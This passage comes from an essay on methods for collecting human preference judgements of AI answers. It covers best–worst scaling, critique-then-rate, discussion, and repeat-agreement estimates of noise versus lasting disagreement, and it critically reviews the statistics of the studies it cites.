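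*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that human experts' agreement on exact scores, measured by alpha, was often close to zero, but that they overlapped more in which ideas they placed in the upper half. Overlap here is the number of ideas both experts chose divided by the number either chose. The two measures have different baselines, since alpha is zero at chance while overlap is about one third when experts pick halves at random.

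### Best–worst scaling

If the middle of a ranking is the least reliable part, a researcher can stop asking for it. In best–worst scaling, raters see a few items at a time and pick only the best and the worst. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher arranges the items in random sets of four, so that each item appears in several sets with different companions.
2. A rater sees one set and picks the best and worst items.
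3. These two picks settle five of the six pairs. If A is best and D worst, A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Only the order of B and C stays unknown.
4. Each item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst.

If an item appears 80 times and is picked as best 40 times and as worst 8 times, its score is (40 − 8) / 80 = 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

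Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Paid online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. For the rating scale, twenty workers rated each term. For best–worst scaling, the researchers made twice as many sets as there were terms, and ten workers judged each set. Both formats therefore used the same number of responses, about 64,000.

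To measure split-half reliability, they divided the responses at random into two halves, calculated every term's score from each half, and correlated the two resulting rankings. They repeated this 100 times and took the average:

| Terms | Best–worst | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong" | 0.91 | 0.78 |
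| Positive phrases with a negation (83) | 0.79 | 0.17 |

Best–worst scaling had a larger advantage over the rating scale when there were fewer responses. It needed three responses per term in each half to reach a reliability of 0.95, while the rating scale needed ten. The advantage was greatest for phrases with a negation, though reliability falls in any group of terms with similar scores, because a little noise can change their order.

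A best–worst response takes more work than a rating, because the worker has to read four terms and make two picks. At a reliability of 0.95, workers had read each term about 12 times in the best–worst format and 10 times on the rating scale. Reading a word takes almost no time, so best–worst scaling probably still took less work here. If reading is most of the work, as it may be for AI answers, these results suggest that best–worst scaling wouldn't reduce the effort.

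High split-half reliability is also weak evidence that raters agree with one another. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer A to B and 40% always prefer B to A. With enough raters, both random halves contain the same mix of preferences, and averaging hides the minority in each. Both halves therefore put A first and reliability is perfect, even though two raters drawn at random agree only 52% of the time.

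Splitting raters by background can reveal such differences. Hollingworth describes data in which the average rankings of two groups of college students matched almost perfectly, while those of students and manual labourers had a large negative correlation. Pooling the students and labourers and splitting them at random would not have shown this.

For long lists, *A Respondent-friendly Method of Ranking Long Lists* proposes a variant in which people pick several top and several bottom items. In a test where people alphabetised words, this seemed easier than ranking the full list, but it was less accurate unless people picked more items as the list grew.

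### Four formats applied to the same AI answers

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues compared six ways of having people evaluate language models. Four produced numbers: ratings on a five-point scale, yes-or-no judgements of whether a text met each criterion, pairwise choices, and best–worst scaling. The other two were interviews and written comments. All participants could write comments alongside their assigned numerical format.

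Twenty people took part, five for each numerical format. They judged eight answers to one question about audio listening tests, a good one and a bad one from each of four models that are now old. GPT-4 came first in all four formats, but the order of the other models varied:

| Format | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | GPT-4 | Llama | Luminous | Mistral |
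| Yes-or-no judgements | GPT-4 | Llama | Luminous | Mistral |
| Pairwise choices | GPT-4 | Luminous | Llama | Mistral |
| Best–worst scaling | GPT-4 | Mistral | Llama | Luminous |

The paper's main text ranks Mistral last in every format, but the best–worst totals in the appendix rank it second. The reported correlations between formats match the appendix. By those totals, the rankings from pairwise choices and best–worst scaling are uncorrelated.

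Results for the individual answers were more alike. The bad answers from Llama, Mistral and Luminous were the bottom three in all four formats, and one of them was little more than the letters A to E. GPT-4's bad answer was readable, which explains why GPT-4 won overall even though another model's good answer scored higher than either of GPT-4's answers in every format.

The other three models each combined one good answer with one failure, so their averages were close (2.72 to 2.89 on the five-point scale). A different group of five people used each format, so chance could easily have changed the order. Popp and colleagues say the study is too small for meaningful comparisons between models. The experiment provides much stronger evidence of agreement on obvious failures than of an effect of format on the rest.

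Pairwise choices took the longest, at 61 minutes on average, compared with 38 for best–worst scaling, 33 for yes-or-no judgements and 26 for ratings. Popp and colleagues estimate that reliable comparisons of the eight answers would take 13 people using ratings and at least 153 using any other format. These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on five people per format.

The interviews showed that nearly half the participants found it hard to decide whether a text was "honest", partly because they couldn't know the intent behind it. Rankings couldn't reveal this difficulty. Some of the variation in the numbers may therefore come from different readings of the criteria.

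### Asking raters to predict other people's rankings

When a question has a correct order, researchers can check which format recovers it. For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) collected 12,384 responses from 1,152 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Each question showed four or five items. Seven of the nine formats combined a vote (a top choice, an unordered top two or three, or a full ranking) with a prediction of how other people would vote, and the other two asked only for a vote.

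Asking people to predict others' answers helps when the majority is wrong and a better-informed minority knows it. Suppose 60% of people think country X has more inhabitants than Y, and 40% correctly say Y. Those who know the answer expect most people to get it wrong, while those who are wrong expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average prediction might be that 20% will say Y. Since 40% actually do, Y is "surprisingly popular", and the method picks it over the majority's choice. Hosseini and colleagues extended this idea to rankings.

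They then pieced together a full order of 36 items from questions with five items each. The table gives the correlation with the correct order (Kendall's tau), averaged over the three subjects, when they combined results by counting each item's head-to-head wins and losses:

| Vote | Prediction | Votes alone | Votes and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | Top choice | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Top choice | Top three | 0.05 | 0.28 |
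| Top choice | Full ranking | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Top two | Top two | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Top three | Full ranking | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Full ranking | Top choice | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Full ranking | Full ranking | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Without predictions, full rankings recovered the order no better than single top choices did. The rule for combining votes mattered more than the format. Under another rule, which orders items by their weakest head-to-head result, votes alone reached 0.36 to 0.41 in every format.

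With predictions, more detailed formats did much better, but raters didn't need to rank everything. Picking two items and predicting others' top two gave a correlation of 0.72, and the highest correlation came from an unordered top three with a predicted ranking. The gain from predictions disappeared in the least detailed formats under the second rule, although Hosseini and colleagues describe it as consistent. With top choices for both vote and prediction, the correlation was 0.40 for votes alone and 0.38 with predictions.

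These gains may not carry over to preferences between AI answers. Hosseini and colleagues assume that each question has one true order. Even for paintings, which they call their most subjective subject, workers estimated auction prices, which are facts, rather than saying which paintings they liked.

With matters of taste, the same method could give a misleading result. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a long answer and 40% a short one, but on average they expect only 20% to prefer the short one. The short answer is surprisingly popular, so it would win under this method. But it would win because raters underestimated how many people prefer short answers, not because the 40% know something the others missed. Predictions could still be useful for measuring whether raters know that others disagree with them, as long as researchers don't use them to correct the vote.

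## Writing a critique before giving a rating

The formats discussed so far differ mainly in the responses they allow. In critique-then-rate, the rater writes a critique before she gives a rating, which can change her judgement as well as the label that records it, as it did in the necklace example.

People often treat four different procedures as one. Each could affect agreement in its own way:

| Procedure | What could raise agreement | What could lower agreement |
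|---|---|---|
| Free critique before the label | The rater reads more carefully, so her judgement contains less momentary noise | Each rater settles on a different reason and gives it extra weight |
| Marking errors before the label | All raters work through the same list of faults | Raters disagree about what counts as an error and how serious it is |
| Justification after the label | Raters expect to defend the label, so they take more care or pick the side that is easier to defend | Probably little, since the label comes first |
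| Reading someone else's critique before judging | All raters start from the same text | Some raters accept the critique and others react against it |

Higher agreement is good if it comes from careful reading, but harder to interpret if it comes from a checklist, because raters are then given criteria for what should matter to them. Reasons that are easy to state can also raise or lower agreement. Raters can name length or a spelling mistake more easily than a slightly cold tone, so if they must give reasons, they may all end up judging length.

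Critique and justification are also harder to separate than the table suggests. A rater who has to explain her first label, as Nvidia's raters did for HelpSteer2-Preference, knows by the second pair that she will have to explain her choice again, so she may start looking for reasons before she chooses.

### Marking errors in translations

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge machine translations of news in three formats:

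- Marking alone: the translator saw one translation at a time, highlighted each error, and gave it a category (such as accuracy, fluency or style) and a severity.
- Marking side by side: the translator marked errors in the same way, but saw two translations of the same text together.
- Choosing side by side: the translator said which of two translations was better or much better, or that they were about the same, and marked nothing.

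In the two marking formats, translators marked errors instead of giving an overall score. A fixed rule assigned 5 points to most major errors and 1 to most minor ones, and the translation with fewer points won. In the paper's example, a story about tourism in Singapore, one translation scored 6 because it called the coronavirus the "new crown" epidemic, a major error, and made a minor grammar mistake. The other scored 3 for three minor errors.

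For each document, the same three translators judged every translation in all three formats. Differences between people therefore can't explain the results, as they could in Bansal and colleagues' study. The researchers tested five pairs of translation systems from Chinese to English and five from English to German, all chosen to be close in quality. They reduced each translator's judgement of a passage to a win for one side or a tie, then calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

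| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking alone | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choosing side by side | 0.238 | 0.240 |

The last two rows come closest to testing whether a critique helps. Marking errors raised alpha by 0.12 for German but by only 0.01 for English, and agreement was low in every format.

Even the gain for German has two possible causes. Translators may have read more carefully when they had to mark errors. The fixed scoring rule also replaced each translator's own sense of how much a clumsy phrase matters, which removes one source of disagreement. Song and colleagues mention Error Span Annotation, in which people mark errors and then give their own overall score. Adding it to the experiment would have helped separate the two causes.

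Song and colleagues suggest that translators who choose without marking have to weigh too many things at once, especially in long passages. Agreement tended to be highest for the shortest passages, but this was true with and without marking. In the longest third of passages, alpha was lower with marking than without it for translations into English (0.171 against 0.208) and higher for translations into German (0.285 against 0.165).

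Seeing both translations had a much larger effect on how consistently each translator marked errors. Two translations of one sentence often share some words, and a translator who marks an error in those words in one translation should mark it in the other too. Translators did so for 26.8% of such errors in English and 45.1% in German when they saw one translation at a time, and for 67.5% and 78.7% when they saw both side by side.

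The abstract gives the average gain as 38.5%, and the main text gives it as 38.05%. Both figures are percentage points, and in relative terms the figure for English more than doubled. Much of the gain is unsurprising, because a translator who sees the same mistake twice on one screen can mark it both times. That can't explain why consistency also rose by 19.5 points for translations that never appeared together. However, the translators marked translations one at a time in 2023 and side by side in 2024, so some of that rise may come from practice.

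Inconsistent marking also creates false winners. If a translator marks an error in one translation but misses the same error in the other, two equally good translations get different scores. This probably explains why only about 7% of pairs were tied when translators marked each translation separately, compared with 12% to 17% when they marked the two side by side and 16% to 19% when they chose between the two.

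But these more consistent translators did not agree with one another much more than before, at least on translations into English. Seeing two translations together seems to have helped each translator apply her own standard more consistently without leading the group to a shared standard.

The side-by-side format also changed what translators noticed. In translations into English, the number of major accuracy errors they marked rose from 2,120 to 3,027, while minor style errors fell from 3,678 to 1,572. Song and colleagues checked 50 passages and found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked when the translation appeared alone. Evaluability predicts this, since a mistranslation is easier to spot when the other version contradicts it. In translations into German, the number of major accuracy errors marked hardly changed (1,652 and 1,695).

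None of this had much effect on which system came out ahead. In nine of the ten pairs, the same system did better under all three formats. In the tenth, choosing reversed the order, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.258).

Song and colleagues conclude that choosing the better translation is faster than marking errors but worse at detecting small differences, because translators call more ties. Their significance tests don't clearly support the second claim. Choosing separated the two systems (p < 0.05) in eight of the ten pairs, and each marking format did so in six. Per translation, choosing took about 60% less time than marking errors in one translation at a time, while marking them side by side took about 20% more. A project could therefore collect choices from three translators in the time that one needs to mark errors side by side. If the aim is only to rank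 systems, collecting the extra choices looks like the better use of that time.

### Pasting evidence for a relevance judgement

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) found a larger effect with a simpler task. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged how relevant web pages were to a search, on a four-point scale. In one version they gave only a label, and in another they also pasted two or three sentences from the page to support the label. Five workers judged each of 700 pages in each version, and the researchers compared their labels with those of trained assessors.

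| Version | Agreement between workers (Fleiss's kappa) | Accuracy, one worker | Accuracy, five workers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.61 | 65% | 86% |
| Label and pasted excerpt | 0.79 | 80% | 92% |
| Review of another worker's label and excerpt | 0.85 | 85% | 96% |

These figures are for relevance judgments reduced to yes or no. In the last row, accuracy is for a first worker plus either one or four reviewers.

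The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated the improvement in the second row, so it came from asking for them. Workers had to find supporting text, and they knew that somebody could check it. Clicking through at random would have saved little effort, since inventing a plausible excerpt takes about as much work as doing the task. We can't tell from the experiment whether workers did better because they looked for evidence before deciding or because they took more care when they had to justify their answers.

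Pasting an excerpt added almost no time for experienced workers. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. They were 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgements. Newcomers took longer to get used to pasting excerpts.

The published figures aren't quite consistent. If single workers were right on 65% of pages and a majority of five on 86%, any two workers could have agreed on at most 69% of pages, which gives a kappa of at most 0.37, well below the reported 0.61. The excerpt version has a similar mismatch, so the direction of the improvement is more certain than its size.

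In the review version, each reviewer saw a first worker's label and excerpt, said whether she agreed, and explained why. Reviewers had the highest agreement of all. Anchoring could explain this, since they all started from the same label. But the reviewers did more than copy the first labels, which were right on 78% of pages. Combining the reviewers' labels corrected 82% of the mistakes without adding new ones.

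One worker marked a page as definitely not relevant to a search for dogs to adopt, but pasted an excerpt saying that all the dogs listed there needed a new home, so the reviewer changed the label to "definitely relevant".

Search relevance is a favourable case for this method because the trained assessors' labels gave the researchers a standard and the page contained the evidence. By contrast, when two people disagree about whether an answer is too blunt, an excerpt shows which sentence each has in mind but not who is right. In *Crowd vs. Expert*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) later used the same design to collect about 25,000 crowd judgements and study why crowd workers and experts disagree.

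### Disagreements that survive a discussion

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested discussion, where people can reply to each other's reasons as well as read them. The study used 316 Mechanical Turk workers and two tasks. In one, workers decided whether a product review was sarcastic. In the other, they used a written definition to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

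Workers first labelled each text alone. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter, though some groups later lost a member. Each group discussed its case in two rounds of text chat. Afterwards, each member privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if all the group's members chose the same label.

Groups of workers were less likely to resolve a case when members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, contradictory evidence in the text, or a vague definition. In the fitted model, the odds of a resolution were about 88% lower when all members called a case subjective than when none did. The same comparison gave odds about 77% lower for contradictory evidence and for vague definitions. However, members gave these explanations after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had just failed to agree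 on it.

Groups resolved other disagreements once someone pointed out an overlooked detail or a false assumption. The two kinds of disagreement did not correspond to different tasks, because groups resolved sarcasm cases at least as readily as cases about places once the model controlled for the other factors.

Disagreement that remains after raters discuss it is more likely to reflect genuine pluralism than disagreement they haven't discussed, but it may still have another cause. For example, the instructions may use a vague term such as "helpful" without explaining it, and raters may agree once the instructions define it.

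Discussion also improved accuracy on the 25 sentences with known answers. Telling workers that others disagreed, without letting them talk, made no detectable difference, and neither did asking them to reconsider. Only 26 and 24 people took part in those two conditions, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. But discussion did significantly better than both, so the improvement seems to have come from exchanging reasons.

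Discussion can also produce agreement through social pressure. Schaekermann and colleagues tried to limit this with private final votes and the "irresolvable" option. They report that groups split two against one settled on the majority's label about half the time, and take this as a sign that dissenters weren't simply giving way. But the remaining groups include some that never settled, so the result doesn't show how often a dissenter persuaded the others. The researchers also offered a bonus when the whole group gave the expert answer, which rewards consensus.

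Labels given after a discussion are no longer independent, so a kappa calculated from them doesn't measure between-rater agreement in the usual sense. Keeping each rater's labels from both before and after the discussion preserves an independent judgement.

### When giving reasons changes the preference

These results suggest that asking for reasons mostly helps, but a well-known experiment on strawberry jam found the opposite. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 students' preferences among jams with experts' ratings. Half of the students wrote why they liked or disliked each of five jams before rating them. The others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject.

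The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports that the ratings of students who gave reasons for their preferences had a correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ratings. The correlation was 0.55 for students who wrote about something else.

A likely explanation is that people write down what they can easily put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then base their rating on those features. What made the jam pleasant may be harder to describe. A second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, compared giving reasons with judging every attribute of every course. According to the abstract of *Thinking Too Much*, judging many attributes can make people discriminate less between the options. If raters score accuracy, clarity, tone and length before giving an overall rating, their overall ratings may therefore bunch together and produce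 more ties.

The MIT Press Reader raises two objections to the usual interpretation of the jam study. First, students' ratings closely matched the reasons they gave, so they may have adjusted one to fit the other because they expected the researchers to check. Second, most of them tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they had to explain each taste from memory. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam, and they agreed with the experts more. Five students are too few to be conclusive, but a rater who can still see the AI answer is in a situation closer to theirs.

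A related claim, that people choose better if a puzzle distracts them from thinking about the decision, has held up badly. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% picked the best option whether they deliberated, did a puzzle or answered at once. This undermines the broader lesson that many people drew from the jam study, that thinking less leads to better choices, but it is not a failed replication of that study because it didn't test written reasons.

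The jam study measured students' agreement with experts, not with one another. If every student had written about chunkiness and rated accordingly, the students would have agreed with one another more and with the experts less. Researchers who measured only agreement between raters would have counted this as an improvement.

Moving away from the experts' ratings also may not have been a mistake. An expert's rating is a reasonable standard for the quality of jam, but not for how much a particular student enjoys it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that changing an attitude after giving reasons isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude could be better informed. They argue that the change can still have bad consequences, because people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked for reasons.

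The experimental results are consistent if the effect of giving reasons depends on whether the important qualities are easy to put into words. People can easily point to a mistranslation or a passage about dogs, and looking for it improves their judgement, but the taste of jam is hard to describe. If these findings carry over to AI answers, which have qualities of both kinds, critiques should help raters find false claims and ignored instructions but may lead them to underweight warmth, wit or rhythm.

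A direct test would randomly assign raters to write either a critique or nothing before making the same forced choice on the same pairs. Raters would also need to judge some pairs again later without writing a critique, to show whether the critique had changed a lasting preference or only the label they gave that day.

### Critiques written by models

A language model can instead write the critique for the rater to read before judging. This saves her time and may alert her to errors she would have missed, such as a wrong date or a bug in code. The closest parallel above is the review of another worker's label and excerpt. It suggests that people can use such help without simply copying it, at least when they can check the evidence themselves.

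If every rater reads the same critique, it can push them all toward the same answer. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the difference each rater perceives between them is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Two raters then agree 50% of the time. If both read a critique that makes answer B seem one point worse, each picks A 84% of the time, and they agree 73% of the time. Agreement rises by the same amount whether the critique identifies a real fault or exaggerates a trivial one.

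Varying the critique would expose this. If half the raters read a critique of A, the other half read a critique of B, and both critiques had the same effect, 84% of the first group would pick B and 84% of the second would pick A, so the overall vote would be even. A third group that reads no critique would show what raters prefer on their own.

When a critique changes raters' ratings by pointing out a fault that they check and confirm, the change is a correction. Raters can't check a judgment such as "dry" in the same way, and they may adopt the model's taste as their own. This suggests limiting model-written critiques to claims that raters can verify, or collecting a label both before and after the critique appears.

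### Opposed reasons for the same choice

Critiques can also reveal pluralism that labels hide completely. Suppose 100 raters compare the two answers to the necklace question, and all prefer B, the short answer that says the choice depends on personal taste. Half write, "B leaves the decision to me." The other half write, "Neither answer picks one, but B wastes less of my time."

Agreement is perfect, yet the two groups want opposite things. Answer C, which only recommends silver, would divide them. The first group would prefer B because C decides for them, and the second would prefer C because it gives a recommendation. A reward model trained only on the choice between A and B cannot detect this split.

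Two raters can also agree in their critiques but give different labels. Both may write that A is thorough but long, and then choose different answers because they weigh thoroughness and length differently.

Fixed scoring rules erase that difference. Under the rule that Song and colleagues used, a translation with one major error gets 5 penalty points and one with four minor errors gets 4, so the second wins. Any two translators who mark those errors will produce the same label, even if one would rather read the first translation. Some of the agreement in marking formats may therefore come from the rule's weights rather than the translators' preferences.

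Using critiques to filter raters carries a similar risk. McDonnell and colleagues raised combined accuracy from 92% to 96% by keeping only labels whose excerpts overlapped with another worker's. An unusual excerpt is a reasonable sign of carelessness when a page has a right answer, but in preference data the same filter would remove people who care about something most raters overlook.

Written reasons still need checking, because the jam study suggests that people may report what is easy to say instead of what influenced their choice. Sorting the reasons also takes judgement, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. A new comparison can test a critique directly. If a rater says she likes B because it leaves the decision to her, she should choose B over C, a response that doesn't. If she chooses C, something else probably drove her first choice.

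## Asking the same rater the same question again

A rater can give a convincing reason for her choice and still pick the other answer a week later. Researchers have to ask her again to find out how often this happens. Once they know how much momentary noise her labels contain, they can estimate how often two raters' lasting preferences differ.

### From repeated labels to opposite preferences

Suppose a rater has a stable preference on every pair, but noise makes her pick the other answer with probability $e$. Her two labels match if neither flips or both do, so the share of matches is

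$$m = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If a rater gives the same answer both times on 82% of pairs, the chance $e$ that any one answer goes against her preference is 0.10, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Her two answers differ on the other 18% of pairs, which is more than $e$ because an error in either answer can make them differ.

Now suppose two equally noisy raters agree with each other on 68% of pairs. If they had the same preference on every pair, they would agree on 82%. Where their preferences are opposite, their labels match only when exactly one of them flips, which happens 18% of the time. If $b$ is the agreement between raters and $d$ is the share of pairs with opposite preferences, then

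$$b = m(1-d) + (1-m)d \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{m-b}{2m-1} = \frac{0.82-0.68}{0.64} \approx 0.22$$

The two raters hold opposite stable preferences on about 22 of every 100 pairs. Their labels differ on 18 of these and match on the other four because of noise. Noise also causes 14 mismatches on pairs where the raters have the same preference, bringing the total number of mismatches to 32.

If one rater is noisier than the other, each needs her own repeat rate:

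$$1-2d = \frac{2b-1}{\sqrt{(2m_1-1)(2m_2-1)}}$$

With repeat rates of 100% and 64%, their average is still 82%, but the estimate of opposite preferences falls from 22% to 16%. Psychologists use the same idea, called correction for attenuation, to estimate how closely two traits are related when the tests for them are unreliable.

The estimate needs many repeats. With 500 independent repeats, the 95% confidence interval around 82% is about 79% to 85%, so $d$ could be anywhere from 19% to 25% even if $b$ is known exactly. With only 20 repeats from a single rater, the interval is 61% to 93%.

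### Memory, learning and uneven noise

The calculation assumes that the rater judges afresh the second time, that her preferences and skill stay the same, and that noise is equally likely on every pair.

The first assumption fails when raters remember their earlier answers. If both raters in the example copied a quarter of their repeats from memory, their fresh judgements would match their first answers on only 76% of pairs. Their true $e$ would then be 0.14, and they would hold opposite preferences on 15% of pairs instead of 22%. Ignoring memory therefore overstates how much of their disagreement is lasting.

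Raters can also learn between rounds, so a changed label may be a correction rather than noise. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had people label techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a longer labelling project. If raters have learned a shared standard, they should agree with one another more in the second round, whereas the same amount of noise in both rounds would leave their agreement unchanged.

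A third round can help detect a real change of mind. Suppose a rater's first two labels differ. If noise is the only cause, her third label has a 50% chance of matching her second. If she has changed her mind, the two will usually match.

Uneven noise is harder to deal with. Suppose both raters see no difference on the same 36% of pairs, where they toss coins, and never make a mistake on the rest. Their repeats still match on 82% of pairs, but agreement of 68% between them implies opposite preferences on only 14%. Uneven noise can also raise that share. If half the pairs are free of noise and all the opposite preferences fall in the noisy half, the same 82% and 68% imply opposite preferences on 50% of pairs.

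A third answer can't separate the coin-tossers from raters who are slightly noisy on every pair, since all three answers match on 73% of pairs in both cases. With four answers, the rates differ slightly, at 69% for the coin-tossers and 66% for the others. Having many raters repeat the same pairs is more practical, because researchers can then estimate the noise on each pair.

### Repeated moral choices

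Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Thirty people in one study and 82 in another took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session mixed six repeated pairs of patients with dozens of new ones. Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer and three divided people.

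In the larger study, people gave their own more frequent answer at least 99% of the time on the obvious pairs, but only 86% to 88% of the time on the divisive ones. Noise varies by item, contrary to the simple formula.

These percentages measure how often a rater gave her more frequent answer, not how often two of her answers match. A rater who answered the same question 20 times by tossing a coin would still average about 59%. The published averages and standard deviations imply that two answers from the same person to a divisive pair match roughly 80% of the time.

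Votes on one divisive pair split almost evenly, 52.9% to 47.1%, so answers from two different people would match only about 50% of the time. When asked again, people repeated their own answers much more often than that. The even split therefore came largely from people who leaned in opposite directions and mostly kept to their choice, rather than from people with no preference.

Accidental clicks probably explain little of the inconsistency. People in the larger study were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. People were less consistent on pairs they found difficult. Statistical models fitted to different sessions also made different predictions, so some people may have changed how they decided. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgement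 when asked again.

### Repeated annotation

Few researchers who collect labels for language technology report repeat agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found only 56 papers that reported it in an archive of more than 80,000. Over half of the 56 were about machine translation.

They then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four tasks and label the same items again two weeks later. They chose items on which earlier annotators had often disagreed, so agreement was probably lower than it would be on ordinary items.

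| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Different people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 |

The offence and reference tasks have two labels each, so the formula applies. It gives flip rates of about 15% for offence and 11% for reference, with raters holding opposite stable judgements on about 12% and 7% of items respectively. On these figures, noise produced most of the disagreement, even though the researchers had picked contested items.

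The gap was widest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a task researchers often treat as objective. Raters may have consistently differed in how strict they were, which is not a difference in values.

Each rater gave the same answer again between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, so a few careless raters don't explain the results. The overall rate of 74.2% is close to the 74.5% that Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found in an earlier experiment on hate speech (*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*).

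Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues proposed diagnosing individual items by how well raters agree with themselves and with one another. If people repeat their own labels but disagree with one another, the item is probably subjective. If they neither repeat their own labels nor agree with one another, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers sorted items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their categories were not significantly related to the agreement figures. The test was weak because the two researchers barely agreed on some tasks (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47). The agreement figures for single items were also imprecise, with only 16 repeats per item.

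Repeat labels are even scarcer for AI answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68.0% repeat agreement, which gives a flip rate of 0.20 under the formula. But with only 75 comparisons, the true repeat agreement could easily be below 60% or above 75%.

### Changing the order, the wording or the delay

Swapping the positions of the answers when a question is repeated exposes a rater's habit of favouring one position. If the question is repeated exactly, a rater who always picks the answer on the left will match herself every time, and the formula will count her habit as a stable preference.

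To measure how often a rater chooses by position, researchers can repeat some pairs in the same order and others in reverse. Suppose her choices match on 82% of the pairs repeated in the same order and 74% of those reversed. If she chooses by position on some pairs and judges the rest on their merits, the difference of 8 percentage points is the share of pairs she decided by position. Boerstler and colleagues varied which patient appeared on the left between repeats, so their instability figures include any effect of position, but its size can't be worked out from them.

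Rewording tests whether a preference depends on the phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues examined scores from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent:

| Request | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | People whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs executives' education | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
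| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret large gaps as a sign that people build their judgements from whatever the wording makes prominent. That is plausible for the reactor prompts, because the average rating also fell by 15 points. But the first prompt was about raising reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the second was about maximising power output, so some people may have seen a real difference in intent.

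Average scores for the app hardly changed. Scores went up for some people and down for others, which ordinary noise could also produce. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so we can't tell whether these shifts were real effects or noise.

A supplementary survey tested rewording with only 15 new participants and two pairs of harm prompts. About 13%, or two people, changed a score by 15 points or more. The average shift was reported as 17.7 points with a standard deviation of 11.5, which suggests shifts of about 10 and 26 for the two pairs. An average of 26 is hard to reconcile with only two people shifting by 15 points or more. Even if both had moved across the entire scale on that pair, the other 13 would have had to move by more than 14 points on average.

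The survey materials also include a different kind of rewording, which keeps the AI answer the same but asks how much people "prefer" it instead of how much they "like" it. This is closer to a change of elicitation format, but the published results cover only the harm prompts.

After a short delay, raters still remember their first answers, but a long delay gives their preferences time to change. In the review by Abercrombie and colleagues, 15 of the 56 papers didn't give enough information to determine the delay, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Two papers compared delays. In one, on matching words between languages, consistency fell steadily from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, Kiritchenko and Mohammad found that ratings also became less consistent as the delay grew from minutes to days. If fading memory were the only cause, consistency should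 level off once raters have forgotten their answers, so a continued decline may mean that their standards or preferences are changing.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, preferably in a different session. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would cost $250. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank ordinary raters by consistency.

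### How common inconsistency is in PRISM and PluriHarms

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri and colleagues, also gives broader estimates. They looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved the same answer to the same prompt. Nearly all the others were scores for different answers to one prompt, which a rater has good reason to score differently. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs, without explaining the discrepancy.

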